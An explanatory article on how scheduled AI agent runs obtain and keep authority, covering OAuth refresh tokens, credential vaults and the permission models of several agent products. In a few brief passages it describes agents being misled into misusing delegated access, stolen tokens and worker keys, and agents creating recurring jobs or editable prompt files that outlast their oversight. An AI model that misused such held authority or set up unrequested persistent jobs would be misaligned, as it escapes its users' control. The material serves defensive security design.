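# Credentials and permissions in scheduled AI agent runs

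## What a scheduled agent run is and where its authority comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and uses tools to do it, for instance to search a mailbox, edit a file or call another company's service. Most agent sessions begin when a person types a request. A scheduled run is a new session that a clock or an event starts instead. The creating session is the earlier one in which a user or an agent set up the run, which may have been an hour or a year before.

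Anthropic offers scheduled runs in Claude Code, its coding agent. A user saves a prompt, picks the code repositories and the connectors (links to outside services such as Slack) that the job needs, and attaches a trigger. The trigger can be a time of day, a call from another program, or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub. When it fires, a new session normally opens in the cloud, so the job runs even when the user's laptop is closed. The desktop version also runs scheduled jobs, but only while the app is open and the computer is awake, and the /loop command repeats a prompt inside a session that is already open. The cloud version is the hardest case for permissions, because the new session has only what somebody saved for it.

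A finance employee might ask an agent on a Monday to email suppliers about unpaid invoices every Friday. The agent has to read the invoice list in the accounting system and send messages through the company's mail service. This access is easy to arrange on Monday. The employee signs in to both systems when prompted, clicks "always allow" when the agent tries to send a test message, and goes back to other work.

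### Why the run cannot stop and ask

If a permission is missing on Monday, the agent shows a sign-in page or asks a question and the employee responds, but on Friday nobody would be there to respond. The run is a process on a server and can't sign in by itself, because signing in takes a person who knows the password or holds the right phone. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that live approval becomes impractical once an agent works hours or days after the instruction, and that access tied to a user's session does not fit work that lasts for days or weeks. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, trace the problem to OAuth, the usual standard for giving programs access to online accounts, which is designed for a person to be present to consent, while agents often act long after anyone last interacted with them.

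A scheduled run can wait for a person's approval. In Claude Code, some actions still bring up a permission prompt, which Anthropic says stays in the run's session until someone opens the session and answers. The Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication protocol sends the request to the user's own device, and South says the agent can carry on with other parts of the job in the meantime. But a job that needs an answer every week is barely automatic, and a Friday reminder that waits until the employee answers the following Tuesday is no longer what the employee scheduled.

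A scheduled run cannot fix a missing sign-in. If the user's GitHub connection has expired when a Claude Code task is due, the scheduler skips that run and any later ones until the user reconnects. After 72 hours without a connection, the task turns off.

So Friday's run depends mostly on authority that somebody arranged beforehand. Authority here means everything a run is able and allowed to do through its combined credentials, permissions and approvals.

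### What can carry over from the creating session

When the employee gives the agent access on Monday, four separate things may carry over to the scheduled run: the identity the run acts under, its credentials for outside services, the saved approvals for its tools, and the written instruction.

A run's identity is the name other systems attribute its actions to. A Claude Code task belongs to one person's account, and its code changes and Slack messages appear under that person's name. This identity does not grant access by itself. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority the agent receives.

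The run gets access to each service through a credential, which is a secret or token that the service accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. It needs one credential for the mail service and another for the accounting system, and either system can cancel its own independently.

A saved approval is a record of a user's "allow" that lets later actions proceed without asking. It normally belongs to the agent software. A mail service, for example, has no record of the approval and would accept a message with or without it; the approval only determines whether the agent asks before sending. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents and found that saved approvals range from a rule for one exact command to a setting for a whole capability, and that some outlast the session in which the user gave them.

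Anthropic treats the employee's instruction, "email suppliers about unpaid invoices every Friday", as an assignment rather than as permission. When a Claude Code task fires, the trigger shows only that an authorized session on the account stored the prompt earlier. The prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for what happens during the new run. If sending a message requires approval, the approval has to come from somewhere else.

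The prompt, schedule, credentials, account and saved approval are kept in different places, so people can change one without changing the others. If the employee rewrites the prompt to cover only invoices more than sixty days late, the mail credential remains as broad as before. If the employee disconnects the mailbox instead, the schedule still starts a run on Friday, but the run cannot send mail. The company could move the job to another account without changing the prompt, though the new account would need its own credentials. If the agent software dropped its saved approval, the mail service would still accept the credential.

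Deleting a scheduled task stops future runs but doesn't necessarily remove the access it used. In Claude Code, connectors belong to the user's account and a task only includes them, so a mail connection would still be available to the next task. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), a proposal, describes a preference that an agent not remain after its task is done. Carrying it out means removing the agent's access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points. Listing these separately suggests that removing one does not remove all the others.

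### How OAuth gives a program access

The credentials in a scheduled agent run often come from OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins with the problems of an older practice, in which users gave a program their password. The program had to store the password, typically as readable text, and could reach far more of the account than it needed. Users could not revoke one program's access without changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too.

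OAuth gives the program its own credential instead of the user's password. In Hardt's example, a person wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. The person is the user ("resource owner" in the specification), and the printing service is the client, the program that wants access. The photo site holds the data and trusts an authorization server to sign people in and issue tokens. The person signs in to the authorization server, so the printing service never sees the password.

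In the invoice example the employee is the user, the agent's platform is the client, and the company's mail system is the service, with the company's sign-in system as the authorization server. On Monday the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The platform sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, with a request for certain scopes. A scope is a named range of actions that a token permits, such as sending mail.
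2. The employee signs in there and consents, which means agreeing that this client may have those scopes.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the platform with a code.
4. The platform trades the code for an access token, and perhaps for a refresh token as well.
5. The platform attaches the access token to each request, and the mail service checks the token before it sends anything.

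Access tokens are short-lived. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives thirty minutes as an example of a token's lifetime. A token issued on Monday morning with that lifetime would expire well before a run on Friday.

A refresh token lets the client regain access after its access token expires. It lasts longer than the access token, and the client sends it only to the authorization server, never to the mail service. The server returns a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one, and the user does not have to sign in again. Jones and colleagues mention this use for cases where no user has an active session any more. The authorization server does not have to issue a refresh token, and storing and renewing one is a separate problem for the platform. But a run that uses OAuth access a user granted days earlier usually depends on a refresh token.

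The employee consented to a client and a set of scopes. An ordinary permission to send mail doesn't specify Fridays, suppliers or invoices, and the token works equally well for a message the employee wants and one the employee would object to. *Artificial Id* (2026), which deals with agents that choose their own next action, concludes that possession of a user's credential is insufficient evidence that the user authorized a particular action. Someone checking the action also has to know which agent started it and which part of the user's delegation covered it.

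OAuth has an extension for describing permissions more finely. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends using it to name specific operations or tools, and suggests tying an agent's permissions to the details of a transaction. These measures narrow what a token can do, but a service cannot use them to find out whether the user has changed their mind.

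### Acting as the user, or for the user under another name

A run that uses the employee's access can appear to the mail service in two ways, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the program is indistinguishable from the user within some defined range of rights. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting for the user.

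Under impersonation, Friday's mail log records the employee writing to forty suppliers at nine in the morning. Under delegation, the log can record that the agent wrote to them on the employee's behalf, because the token names both the user whose rights are being used (the "subject") and the program using them (the "actor"). McGuinness (2026) points out in a draft proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that the existing mechanisms do not provide a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token.

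Organizations tend to run agents on borrowed or shared identities. South observes that logs often record an agent's call the same way they would record the user's. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities. The rest run them on shared API keys (fixed secrets that a program sends with its requests) or on credentials inherited from people.

An agent can also have permissions that don't come from any user. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an invoice-processing agent similar to the one here. When the company deploys the agent, it gives the agent its own narrow rights to read invoices, look up purchase orders, and make payments under strict limits. When someone in accounts payable starts a session, the agent also receives a token that names both the employee and the agent and lets it view invoices and propose payments for certain cost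 centres. If the agent ran on a Friday with nobody signed in, it would still have its own rights, but it would have the employee's only if somebody had kept the token.

A separate name for the agent makes the record clearer and makes it possible to cut off the agent without locking out the person. It does not reduce the run's power, since a delegated token with permission to send mail can send as much mail as an impersonating one with the same permission. The standard rule for how much power to grant is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 and which says that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Limiting permissions is especially important because an outsider may lead a run to misuse authority it holds from someone else, which makes the run what security researchers call a confused deputy.

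### Friday

On Wednesday the employee changes jobs within the company and no longer wants the emails sent, but forgets about the scheduled task.

If the employee had left the company, somebody would probably have closed the account, and most of the credentials would have stopped working. The outcome of a transfer is less certain. Many companies connect their personnel records to their access systems, which, as South describes, can then update people's permissions when they move roles. So the accounting system may or may not have shut the employee out by Wednesday evening. The employee still has the same mailbox, and nobody has a reason to change it. The refresh token still works, the click on "always allow" is still on file, and the prompt is the same as it was on Monday. No system has a record that the employee has changed their mind.

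Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe this as the problem of the periodic agent. No user is present to judge the risks when a cycle begins, and the organization's policies may have changed since the last one. The invoice job has both difficulties, and its user has also quietly withdrawn their support. There may also be a successor in finance who wants the reminders to continue but has never given the agent permission for anything.

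At nine on Friday the clock starts a new session under the employee's name. What may it do?

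## Whose account current products use for scheduled runs

Most personal agents run scheduled work on the accounts of the person who set it up. Products for companies can also run it on the account of whoever built the agent, or on an account the company created for the agent alone.

### Runs on the user's own accounts

A new cloud task in Claude Code starts with every connector the user has. This was the default in July 2026, when the feature was called "routines", and it was still the default on 12 November. The user can remove connectors while creating the task, but the run can read and write through any that remain. If an employee once connected Slack and a project tracker and doesn't remove them, a task that needs only mail and invoices can use them too.

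The task's network settings do not restrict its connectors. By default a run can reach only a list of common development sites, but connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so the list doesn't apply to it. Limiting network access therefore leaves the run's access to Slack or mail unchanged.

Anthropic has also loosened one limit on what a run can do to code. In July, a run could upload changes only to branches (separate lines of work within a code repository) whose names began with "claude/", unless the user lifted the restriction. By November, the run still used these branches by default, but the prompt could direct it to any other branch, and Anthropic referred users to GitHub's branch rules for a firm limit. On Anthropic's cloud, GitHub applies those rules to the access the user connected, so the run can bypass any rule that this access can bypass. The same task may therefore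 be able to change code when a senior engineer schedules it but not when a junior colleague does.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks also use the apps the user has connected, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* (updated 28 November 2026). A user can share a task by sending a link, which includes the title, instructions and schedule but no app credentials. The recipient's copy runs on the recipient's own connections. The employee's successor in finance could therefore take over the Friday reminder without getting access to anybody else's mailbox, but somebody would still have to stop the employee's original task, which is separate.

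Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, can also work outside connected apps. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, as of 24 October 2026, says that Spark can use the Chrome browser on the user's computer, where it has access to every site the user has signed in to. If the computer is off, Spark may switch to a remote browser, which keeps cookies with sign-in details from earlier sessions. An OAuth scope does not limit what Spark can do on a site it reaches this way. Google says that Spark restricts its browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task, but that limit is in Google's software, and the website receives only the user's ordinary sign-in.

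Other schedulers run on the user's own computer, where the agent can also get at local files and programs. Claude Code's desktop tasks work this way, and its /loop command takes its connections from the session in which the user started it, as Anthropic notes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Automations*, as of 26 May 2026, has these jobs run in the background under the user's default sandbox settings. A sandbox is a barrier around a program that limits what it can touch, and Codex offers three levels:

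- With read-only access, any attempt to change a file or use the network fails.
- With workspace-write access, the agent can change files inside the project folder, but an attempt to go outside it or use the network fails unless the user has made an exception.
- With full access, the agent can change files, run commands and use the network without asking.

A developer who chose full access for work they were watching has also chosen it for the job that runs overnight.

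OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves, leaves still more to the user. In early 2026 its scheduler was part of the gateway, the process that keeps the agent running. The gateway stored timed jobs, called cron jobs after the Unix scheduler, and woke the agent when one was due. A job could continue the agent's main conversation or start a separate session. It used the keys and logins that the user had given the agent, and could do whatever the agent could do on the machine. A user who wanted the invoice job to have a narrower mail credential than the rest of the agent would have had to set that up themselves.

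### Runs on the builder's account or the agent's own

An agent that serves a whole department could get its access from its builder, its users, or an account of its own. For example, someone in IT might build an invoice agent for the finance team, and the company might give the agent its own mailbox.

In ChatGPT's workspace agents, the builder chooses between two account settings for each app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* as of 22 November 2026. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent signs in to the app themselves. With an "agent-owned account", the agent uses one shared connection and nobody has to sign in during the run. OpenAI recommends using a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, for the shared connection. A builder can use a personal account instead, but OpenAI warns that other people may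 then reach the builder's data or act as the builder.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in Slack and other non-interactive settings generally use shared or builder-configured connections, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. The same applies to scheduled runs. If the IT colleague connected a personal mailbox, the suppliers would receive their reminders from that colleague's address.

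The person who writes an agent's instructions may also be different from the person whose account the agent uses to carry them out. An agent's owner can let colleagues edit it, and they can then rewrite its instructions and publish a new version while some of the app accounts it uses remain tied to the owner. Administrators can separately control who publishes agents with agent-owned connections, so a company can let employees build agents without letting them share their own access.

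Agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can start from a trigger, such as a timer or a new file. The run uses the credentials of the "maker", Microsoft's word for the person who built the agent. In July 2026 Microsoft began previewing triggers that use each end user's credentials instead. An administrator can also block maker credentials. Maker credentials are convenient because one sign-in covers everyone, but colleagues may be able to misuse the maker's access. End-user credentials keep each person's access separate, but each person has to supply a credential before the run.

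### The user's account with fewer permissions

Google's Workspace Studio lets employees build automated "flows" without writing code. Google announced in *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (17 August 2026) that new flows would run as the user but with only the privileges each flow needs. By default, a flow's actions appear under its own name alongside the owner's details, but an administrator can have them appear under the owner's name instead. This naming feature is in beta. Both changes apply only to newly created flows, so for now a company may also be running older flows with broader access.

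Google limits a flow's permissions by requesting them step by step. It explained on 25 August that the first time a user adds a step such as "send an email", a sign-in page asks for the scopes that the step requires. The flow then uses those scopes in the background, even when the user has signed out.

In Google's list of scopes, the minimum access varies by step. A step that creates a to-do item gets access only to Google Tasks. A step that sends an email gets scopes to send, compose and read mail, and even a step that only notifies the owner by email can read the mailbox. Steps that ask Gemini a question get access to the user's entire Drive, along with documents, spreadsheets and search. An invoice flow built from these steps could send the Friday reminders, but it could also read the employee's other mail.

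According to Google, flows can by default access the same Workspace data as their creator. A flow with permission to read spreadsheets can therefore read a salary sheet as well as an invoice list if its creator can open both. This is still safer than giving the flow the whole account, because a flow with no Calendar step has no Calendar access.

### What happens when an action needs approval

Several products require a person's approval for actions such as sending forty emails to suppliers. In July 2026, cloud runs in Anthropic's Claude Code had no approval prompts and could use every tool in an included connector. In the November version, a new cloud session normally begins in "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The run still stops for a person in some cases, such as when a user's rule requires a prompt for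 a certain action or when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the run.

So a cloud run now has a check on its actions, but a model usually does the checking. The employee may also miss a problem, because Claude Code marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, even if a connector was missing or the work didn't get done. To find out whether the suppliers received anything, the employee has to open the run and read it.

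Claude Code's desktop tasks depend much more on the user. The user sets a permission mode for each task, and a run stalls if it reaches a prompt that nobody answers. Anthropic's documentation of 16 November advised users to prevent this by running a new task once by hand and clicking "always allow" at each prompt. Later runs then skip most of those prompts, and the user can see and revoke the saved approvals on the task's page. A later run could still stall if the agent does something that needs approval and didn't come up in the trial run. Some tools require approval on every call and offer no "always allow" option, so a task that needs one of them stalls every time.

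ChatGPT pauses a scheduled task when an action needs approval, which may include sending a message or changing data in another service. How often it pauses depends on the user's settings for each app. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* listed options ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which was available only for some apps and accounts. These settings control only when ChatGPT asks for approval. To remove an app's access, the user has to disconnect the app.

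Workspace agents need approval by default before they write to an app, but the builder can change this to "Never ask" for some apps. The builder can also limit what the agent may request, for example by allowing email only to addresses at one company. Such a rule would suit the invoice job fairly well, because it would still apply on a Friday with nobody watching. However, it restricts only the request. In OpenAI's example, a builder bars an agent from searching mail for the word "confidential", but a different, permitted search could still return a message containing it.

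Google designed Gemini Spark to ask before it sends messages, changes the user's data or buys something. Google also warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling anything sensitive. The warning suggests that Google does not expect the confirmations to prevent every unintended action. In Workspace Studio, an administrator can require the user to confirm any step that shares data outside the company. Under that setting, the employee would have to confirm the reminders to suppliers every week.

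Unlike ChatGPT, Codex runs automations without requesting approval where the organization allows it. The sandbox limits what an automation can do, and any action outside it fails instead of waiting for approval. If an administrator has disallowed running without approval requests, the automation follows the approval behaviour of the user's selected mode.

### Agents that set up the schedule

In most of these products, the user can describe the job in conversation instead of filling in a form, and the agent creates the schedule. In Claude Code's command-line version, the user types /schedule, and Claude asks about the timing, repositories and prompt before it saves the task. The command does not work inside a cloud session, so a cloud run cannot use it to set up another run.

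Claude has more freedom on the desktop. In any session there, a user can ask it to create, edit or pause local tasks, though only the user can delete one. The creation form rejects schedules that repeat more than once an hour, but Claude can set one up on request. A task can change its own schedule or prompt only if the user starts the run by hand and approves each change. However, the prompt is a text file on the user's computer, and edits to it take effect at the next run, so any program that can write to that file could change the prompt without the user's approval.

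Codex can create and update automations from an ordinary conversation, and so can its skills, which are saved instructions for particular kinds of work. OpenAI's example is a skill for looking after a proposed code change, which could set up a recurring job to check for reviewers' comments and fix the problems they raise. A user who starts such a skill for help with one change may end up with a recurring job. OpenClaw also gave its agent a tool for creating cron jobs.

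Users can set up schedules in conversation with Gemini Spark too. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, as of 26 July 2026, users could create a timed schedule by hand but had to ask Gemini to create one that starts when a certain email arrives.

When a user connects a bank or other financial account to ChatGPT's finance feature, ChatGPT may create a weekly update task that the user didn't request. The user can pause or delete the task, but only if they know it exists. OpenAI's help page includes an entry for people wondering why they received an update they never set up.

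### Settings that apply to later runs

Some changes made after a scheduled task is created still affect its later runs. A Claude Code cloud task downloads its repositories again for each run and follows its environment's current network policy, so a policy change applies from the next run. If an organization's owner turns scheduled tasks off, existing ones stop running. On the desktop, permission rules in the user's general settings file apply alongside the task's own mode, so a rule the user adds there for another project could also let a scheduled task do more.

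Workspace Studio gives administrators finer control over existing flows, but only those of the newer kind. An administrator can pause one of these flows, or remove its Drive access while leaving its Gmail access. A flow that has lost some of its access may still run, but it may not work as its owner expects.

Turning off Gemini Spark pauses all its schedules and deletes the sign-in details saved in its remote browser. Turning it back on automatically resumes the schedules. An employee who turned Spark back on months later for another purpose would also restart their old Friday reminders, unless they had deleted them.

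The products differ mainly in these respects:

| Product and date of description | Whose account | Connections available by default | When an action needs approval | Who can set the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud tasks (12 November 2026) | The user's | All the user's connectors | A classifier decides most cases; some wait for the user | The user, or Claude on request |
| Claude Code desktop tasks (16 November 2026) | The user's | The user's configured tools and connectors, plus local files | The run stalls until the user answers | The user, or Claude on request |
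| ChatGPT scheduled tasks (28 November 2026) | The user's | Supported apps the user has connected | The task pauses | The user, or ChatGPT; the finance task can appear unasked |
| ChatGPT workspace agents (22 November 2026) | Each user's or a shared one, chosen per app | Apps the builder adds | Write actions ask, unless the builder changes this | The builder |
| Codex automations (26 May 2026) | The user's, within the default sandbox | Plugins and skills available to Codex | The run does not ask, where the organization allows this | The user, Codex or a skill |
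| Gemini Spark (24 October 2026) | The user's | Connected apps and signed-in websites | Spark asks before certain actions | The user, or Gemini on request |
| Workspace Studio (August 2026) | The owner's, with actions under the flow's name by default | Scopes the owner approved for each step | Administrators can require confirmation for external sharing | The flow's owner |
| Copilot Studio (July 2026) | The maker's, or each end user's in preview | Connections the maker added | The maker has to build in an approval step | The maker |
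| OpenClaw (early 2026) | Whatever accounts the host supplied | Whatever the host configured | Depends on the host's settings | The host, or the agent |

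## Refresh tokens and credential vaults

When one of these products reads a mailbox at 6 a.m., it usually depends on a refresh token that it obtained earlier, while the user was present. The finance employee might add a second job that summarizes suppliers' replies before work each weekday. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, has a tutorial with a similar example, in which a digest reads a user's Google Drive and posts to Slack at six.

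### From the consent page to the 6 a.m. call

When the employee connects a Gmail mailbox on Monday afternoon, the platform requests offline access from Google along with the scopes it needs. Google's *Upcoming changes to OAuth 2.0 endpoint* defines this as access that lets a server get new access tokens when the user isn't present. Google uses a separate request parameter for this, while many other providers use a scope called offline_access. If the platform doesn't request offline access, it may receive a token that works only for the rest of the afternoon and have no way to get a new one on Tuesday morning.

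Once the employee consents, the platform can use the access token straight away, perhaps for a trial run, and it saves the refresh token. Google tells developers to keep refresh tokens for future use but leaves the storage to them. In a simple system, the refresh token is encrypted and stored in the platform's database with those of every other customer who has connected a mailbox.

On Tuesday at six the run proceeds like this:

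1. The scheduler looks up whose job it is and loads that person's refresh token.
2. The platform sends the token to Google's authorization server, along with its own client ID and client secret. The client secret works like a password for the platform itself.
3. The authorization server checks that the refresh token is still valid and belongs to this client, then returns an access token that lasts about an hour.
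4. The platform calls Gmail with the access token, and Gmail returns the messages.
5. If the job takes longer than the access token lasts, Gmail rejects the next call and the platform repeats the exchange. If the provider sends a new refresh token at any point, the platform saves it in place of the old one.

The refresh token remains usable even if the employee signed out on Monday evening. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that changing the default length of a Google browser session does not affect OAuth clients, which can keep using a refresh token until one of a few specific events ends it.

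### How long the access lasts

Access tokens are short-lived because they can be hard to cancel. Under its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice keeps Microsoft access tokens at the default of one hour and refuses requests for longer ones. The ministry explains that it could not end a session using a stolen eight-hour token until the token expired. It tells developers to use refresh tokens instead.

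Refresh tokens have no comparable convention. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which maintains OAuth, notes that the OAuth 2.0 standard has no binding language on whether refresh tokens expire, so each provider sets its own rules. The table below draws on Google's and Microsoft's developer documentation, and on a summary of Google's rules by Unified.to, which builds software integrations.

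| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lifetime | No general end date, but the token lapses after six months without use | 90 days by default, with a new token at each use |
| Shorter lifetimes | 7 days if the developer's project is still in "Testing" and asks for more than basic profile details | 24 hours for apps that run inside a web page, and for sign-in by a one-time code sent by email |
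| Limit on number | 100 per account for each client; the next one cancels the oldest without warning | No such limit in the refresh token documentation |
| The user changes their password | Ends tokens that include mail scopes | Leaves tokens issued to server applications with their own secret |
| The user revokes the access | Ends the token | Ends the token |

A daily job stays well within the ordinary limits. A quarterly job on a Microsoft account is likely to fail unless the platform renews the token between runs, because most quarters are longer than 90 days. An annual job on a Google account has the same problem with the six-month rule.

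The seven-day rule affects people who build their own agents. If someone connects Gmail on a Monday and leaves the project in "Testing", a job scheduled for Fridays will succeed that week and fail the next. The limit of 100 tokens matters more for shared accounts. If 100 colleagues have each connected the same finance mailbox to the same platform, the next colleague to connect it will cut off the first without warning.

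A password change can stop a scheduled job on one mail service but not on another. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that applications with mail scopes stop syncing until the user signs in to them again, so an employee who changes a Google password would stop the 6 a.m. summary. If the mailbox were in Outlook and the platform ran on a server, the job would continue. Even a reset by an administrator might not stop it. According to Microsoft, a reset in the Azure portal leaves such a platform's token valid, while a reset in either of two other Microsoft admin centres revokes it.

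Administrators at companies that use Google Cloud can make users sign in again after a set period of 1 to 24 hours. This also applies to outside applications with the general Google Cloud scope, whose calls then fail much as they would after a revocation. Google tells developers not to put a user's credentials on a server for long-running jobs, because nobody will be there to sign in again. It offers service accounts for work between servers instead. A job that only reads mail doesn't need the Google Cloud scope, so this policy would not interrupt it.

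Apart from such special cases, the time limits mostly remove unused access. The employee's forgotten job uses its access every weekday, so Google's six-month limit never applies, and Microsoft issues a new 90-day token with each run. A job nobody wants can therefore keep its access for years.

### Rotation and binding

A refresh token is worth stealing because it lasts so long. For clients that can't store a secret securely, such as an app on a laptop or phone, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700, 2025) requires the authorization server either to rotate refresh tokens or to bind them to the client.

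With rotation, each refresh token works only once. When the app uses one, the server returns a new one along with the access token, cancels the old one, and records the link between them. Suppose the Friday reminders run from an app on the employee's laptop, and on Saturday a thief copies the app's refresh token. On Sunday the thief uses it and receives the replacement. The app still has the old token, and when it tries to use it on Friday, the server detects that it has already been used. The server can't determine which request came from the thief, so it cancels the replacement too, and the employee has to sign in again.

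This stops a thief from sharing the access unnoticed for months. How soon it works depends on the job's schedule. In this example the thief has access to the mailbox for five days, but a job that ran every morning would have exposed the theft on Monday. If the thief had waited until after the Friday run, the stolen copy would have been useless, and trying it would have raised the alarm.

Rotation also makes unattended runs more fragile. If the app crashes after the server has issued a replacement token but before the app has saved it, the app is left with a cancelled token. If two runs start together and share one refresh token, the server may treat the reuse as theft. Both faults are minor when a user is there to sign in again, but they cause an unattended run to fail.

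Microsoft issues a new refresh token each time one is used, but it does not revoke the old one, which it tells developers to delete securely. A stolen copy of the old token may therefore still work, and its use would not reveal the theft as RFC 9700 intends.

Binding makes a copied token useless to anyone except the client that received it. A platform that runs on a server already has a simple form of this, because it must send its client secret with the refresh token, so a thief who takes only the token can't redeem it. Microsoft binds its refresh tokens to a user and a client, but not to one service. The client can use the same refresh token to get access tokens for any service where it has permission. A token saved for a mail job might therefore also give access to the employee's files, if the employee had allowed both.

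*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (2023), or RFC 9449, offers stronger protection for the tokens of an app that cannot keep a secret. The app creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one, and the server ties the tokens it issues to the public one. With each request, the app sends a small signed message stating the request's type, address and time. The server rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature, so someone who finds the token in a log or a backup can't use it. A thief who can run programs on the same machine may still be able to use it, by copying the private key or having the app sign requests.

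Both methods test whether the right software holds the token. It still does after the employee changes jobs on Wednesday, so the Friday run presents the newest token with a valid signature and the server accepts it. Watson (2026) states in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, a later version of the IETF draft, that refresh tokens only provide new access tokens within an existing authorization and neither grant nor renew that authorization.

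Watson's draft also covers users who put a time limit on the authorization itself. A limit would help with forgotten jobs, since the employee could have allowed the reminders only until the end of the quarter. But the employee would have had to choose that date on Monday, before there was any reason to expect a transfer.

### Refresh tokens in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The agent's software is the client, and it uses the mail service's functions through a program called an MCP server. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes how an authorization server issues short-lived access tokens that work only for that MCP server. Because these tokens expire soon, a scheduled run that uses MCP needs a refresh token just as any other run does.

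The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026, which was current in September, specifies how clients request refresh tokens. They do so through the offline_access scope, according to Descope, a sign-in company. The change came from a proposal to make these requests explicit. According to the proposal, authorization servers behave inconsistently when a client doesn't explicitly ask for a refresh token, so some users have to sign in repeatedly and some clients receive tokens they can't store securely. The proposal's guidance is for clients that intend to use refresh tokens and can keep them safe.

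Under the proposal, an MCP server also should not list offline_access among the scopes it requires from clients, because the server never needs a refresh token. A mail service can answer the 6 a.m. request with an access token alone. The client needs the refresh token to get a new access token for the next morning's run.

The revision also covers clients that need more access partway through their work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, a client should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for new ones. This prevents a new sign-in from breaking something that used to work, but it probably also lets access build up. If the employee approves deleting mail during one afternoon's cleaning, the platform may save a refresh token that covers reading, sending and deleting, and the morning summary would then run with all three permissions.

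### Vaults that hand over a token and vaults that keep it

A developer who runs agents for many users can store all the users' refresh tokens or pay someone else to store them. A credential vault is a service that stores credentials and either supplies them to an agent or uses them on the agent's behalf.

Auth0, a company that provides sign-in services, sells Token Vault, which stores users' connections to outside services such as Google. An application normally sends the vault a token from the user's current session and receives an access token for the outside service. Auth0's *Privileged Worker Token Exchange with Token Vault* explains that a background program has no user session to take that first token from.

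*Token Vault Privileged Worker* (Lal, 2026) announced Auth0's solution on 30 July. The background program, or worker, has its own private key. At six it writes a short request for access on a certain user's behalf, signs it with the key and sends it to Auth0. Auth0 checks the signature and the user's connected account, then returns an access token for Gmail. The worker calls Gmail itself and discards the token when it expires.

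The worker no longer has to store a refresh token for each user. It still holds a Gmail access token that works for about an hour, and anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires. Whether the token reaches the language model depends on how the developer built the worker. A careful developer handles the token in ordinary program code and gives the model only the mail. According to Auth0's documentation, a worker can also receive a refresh token instead of an access token, in which case it would be storing long-lived credentials again.

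Anthropic uses the other design in Claude Managed Agents, a service on which developers run their own agents. In June 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced scheduled deployments and vault storage for environment variables. An environment variable is a named setting that programs read when they start, and developers often use one to hold an API key. According to ClaudeKit's *What's new in Claude Managed Agents*, each scheduled run works in a sandbox where the variable contains only a placeholder. When a program in the sandbox sends a request to a domain the developer has approved, Anthropic's system puts the real key into the request as it leaves.

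An agent in this arrangement can't reveal the key, even if someone tricks it into printing all its settings. It also can't send the key to an attacker's website, because that domain isn't on the list. Developers can get the same protection when they run the sandbox elsewhere. Anthropic said in May that the firewall of Vercel, an outside provider, adds credentials at the network boundary so that they never enter the sandbox.

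The agent can still use the key. Kernel, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, told Anthropic that its agent connects directly to the databases where Kernel tracks usage and customer conversations, and flags sudden surges. If someone misled that agent, it could presumably still read any customer conversation the key gives access to. An agent that handles invoices may likewise be able to email them to a stranger, even if it can't send out its mail key.

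Keeping the token away from the agent also limits which programs the agent can use. The vault has to recognize the request and put the key in the right place, so Anthropic's version works with command-line tools that send their credentials over HTTP. A vault that hands over the token works with nearly any program, since the worker makes the call however the service requires.

### What a thief gains from the worker's key

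A worker has to prove its identity to the vault somehow, and the private key it uses for this becomes a valuable secret in its own right. Consider a platform with 300 users who have each connected a mailbox:

- A stolen access token opens one mailbox for up to an hour.
- A stolen refresh token opens one mailbox until something ends the token, provided the thief can also satisfy any rotation or binding rules.
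- A stolen worker key may open all 300. The thief signs a statement for each user in turn, and the vault returns a fresh access token every time.

In the last case, the thief's access depends on how much the vault lets one worker do. If the key works only for the finance team's mail connections, the thief gets only those. The thief also needs to know how the vault identifies users. But none of the 300 users has to be present, because the vault is designed to work in their absence, and the thief's requests can look like the worker's usual morning run.

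The platform can stop this by removing one key, which is much easier than cancelling refresh tokens for 300 accounts. It can also check the vault's records for requests at odd times. But the access tokens the thief has already collected will work until they expire, so the mailboxes may stay open for up to an hour after the platform removes the key. If the vault has given the thief any refresh tokens, the platform has to cancel those separately.

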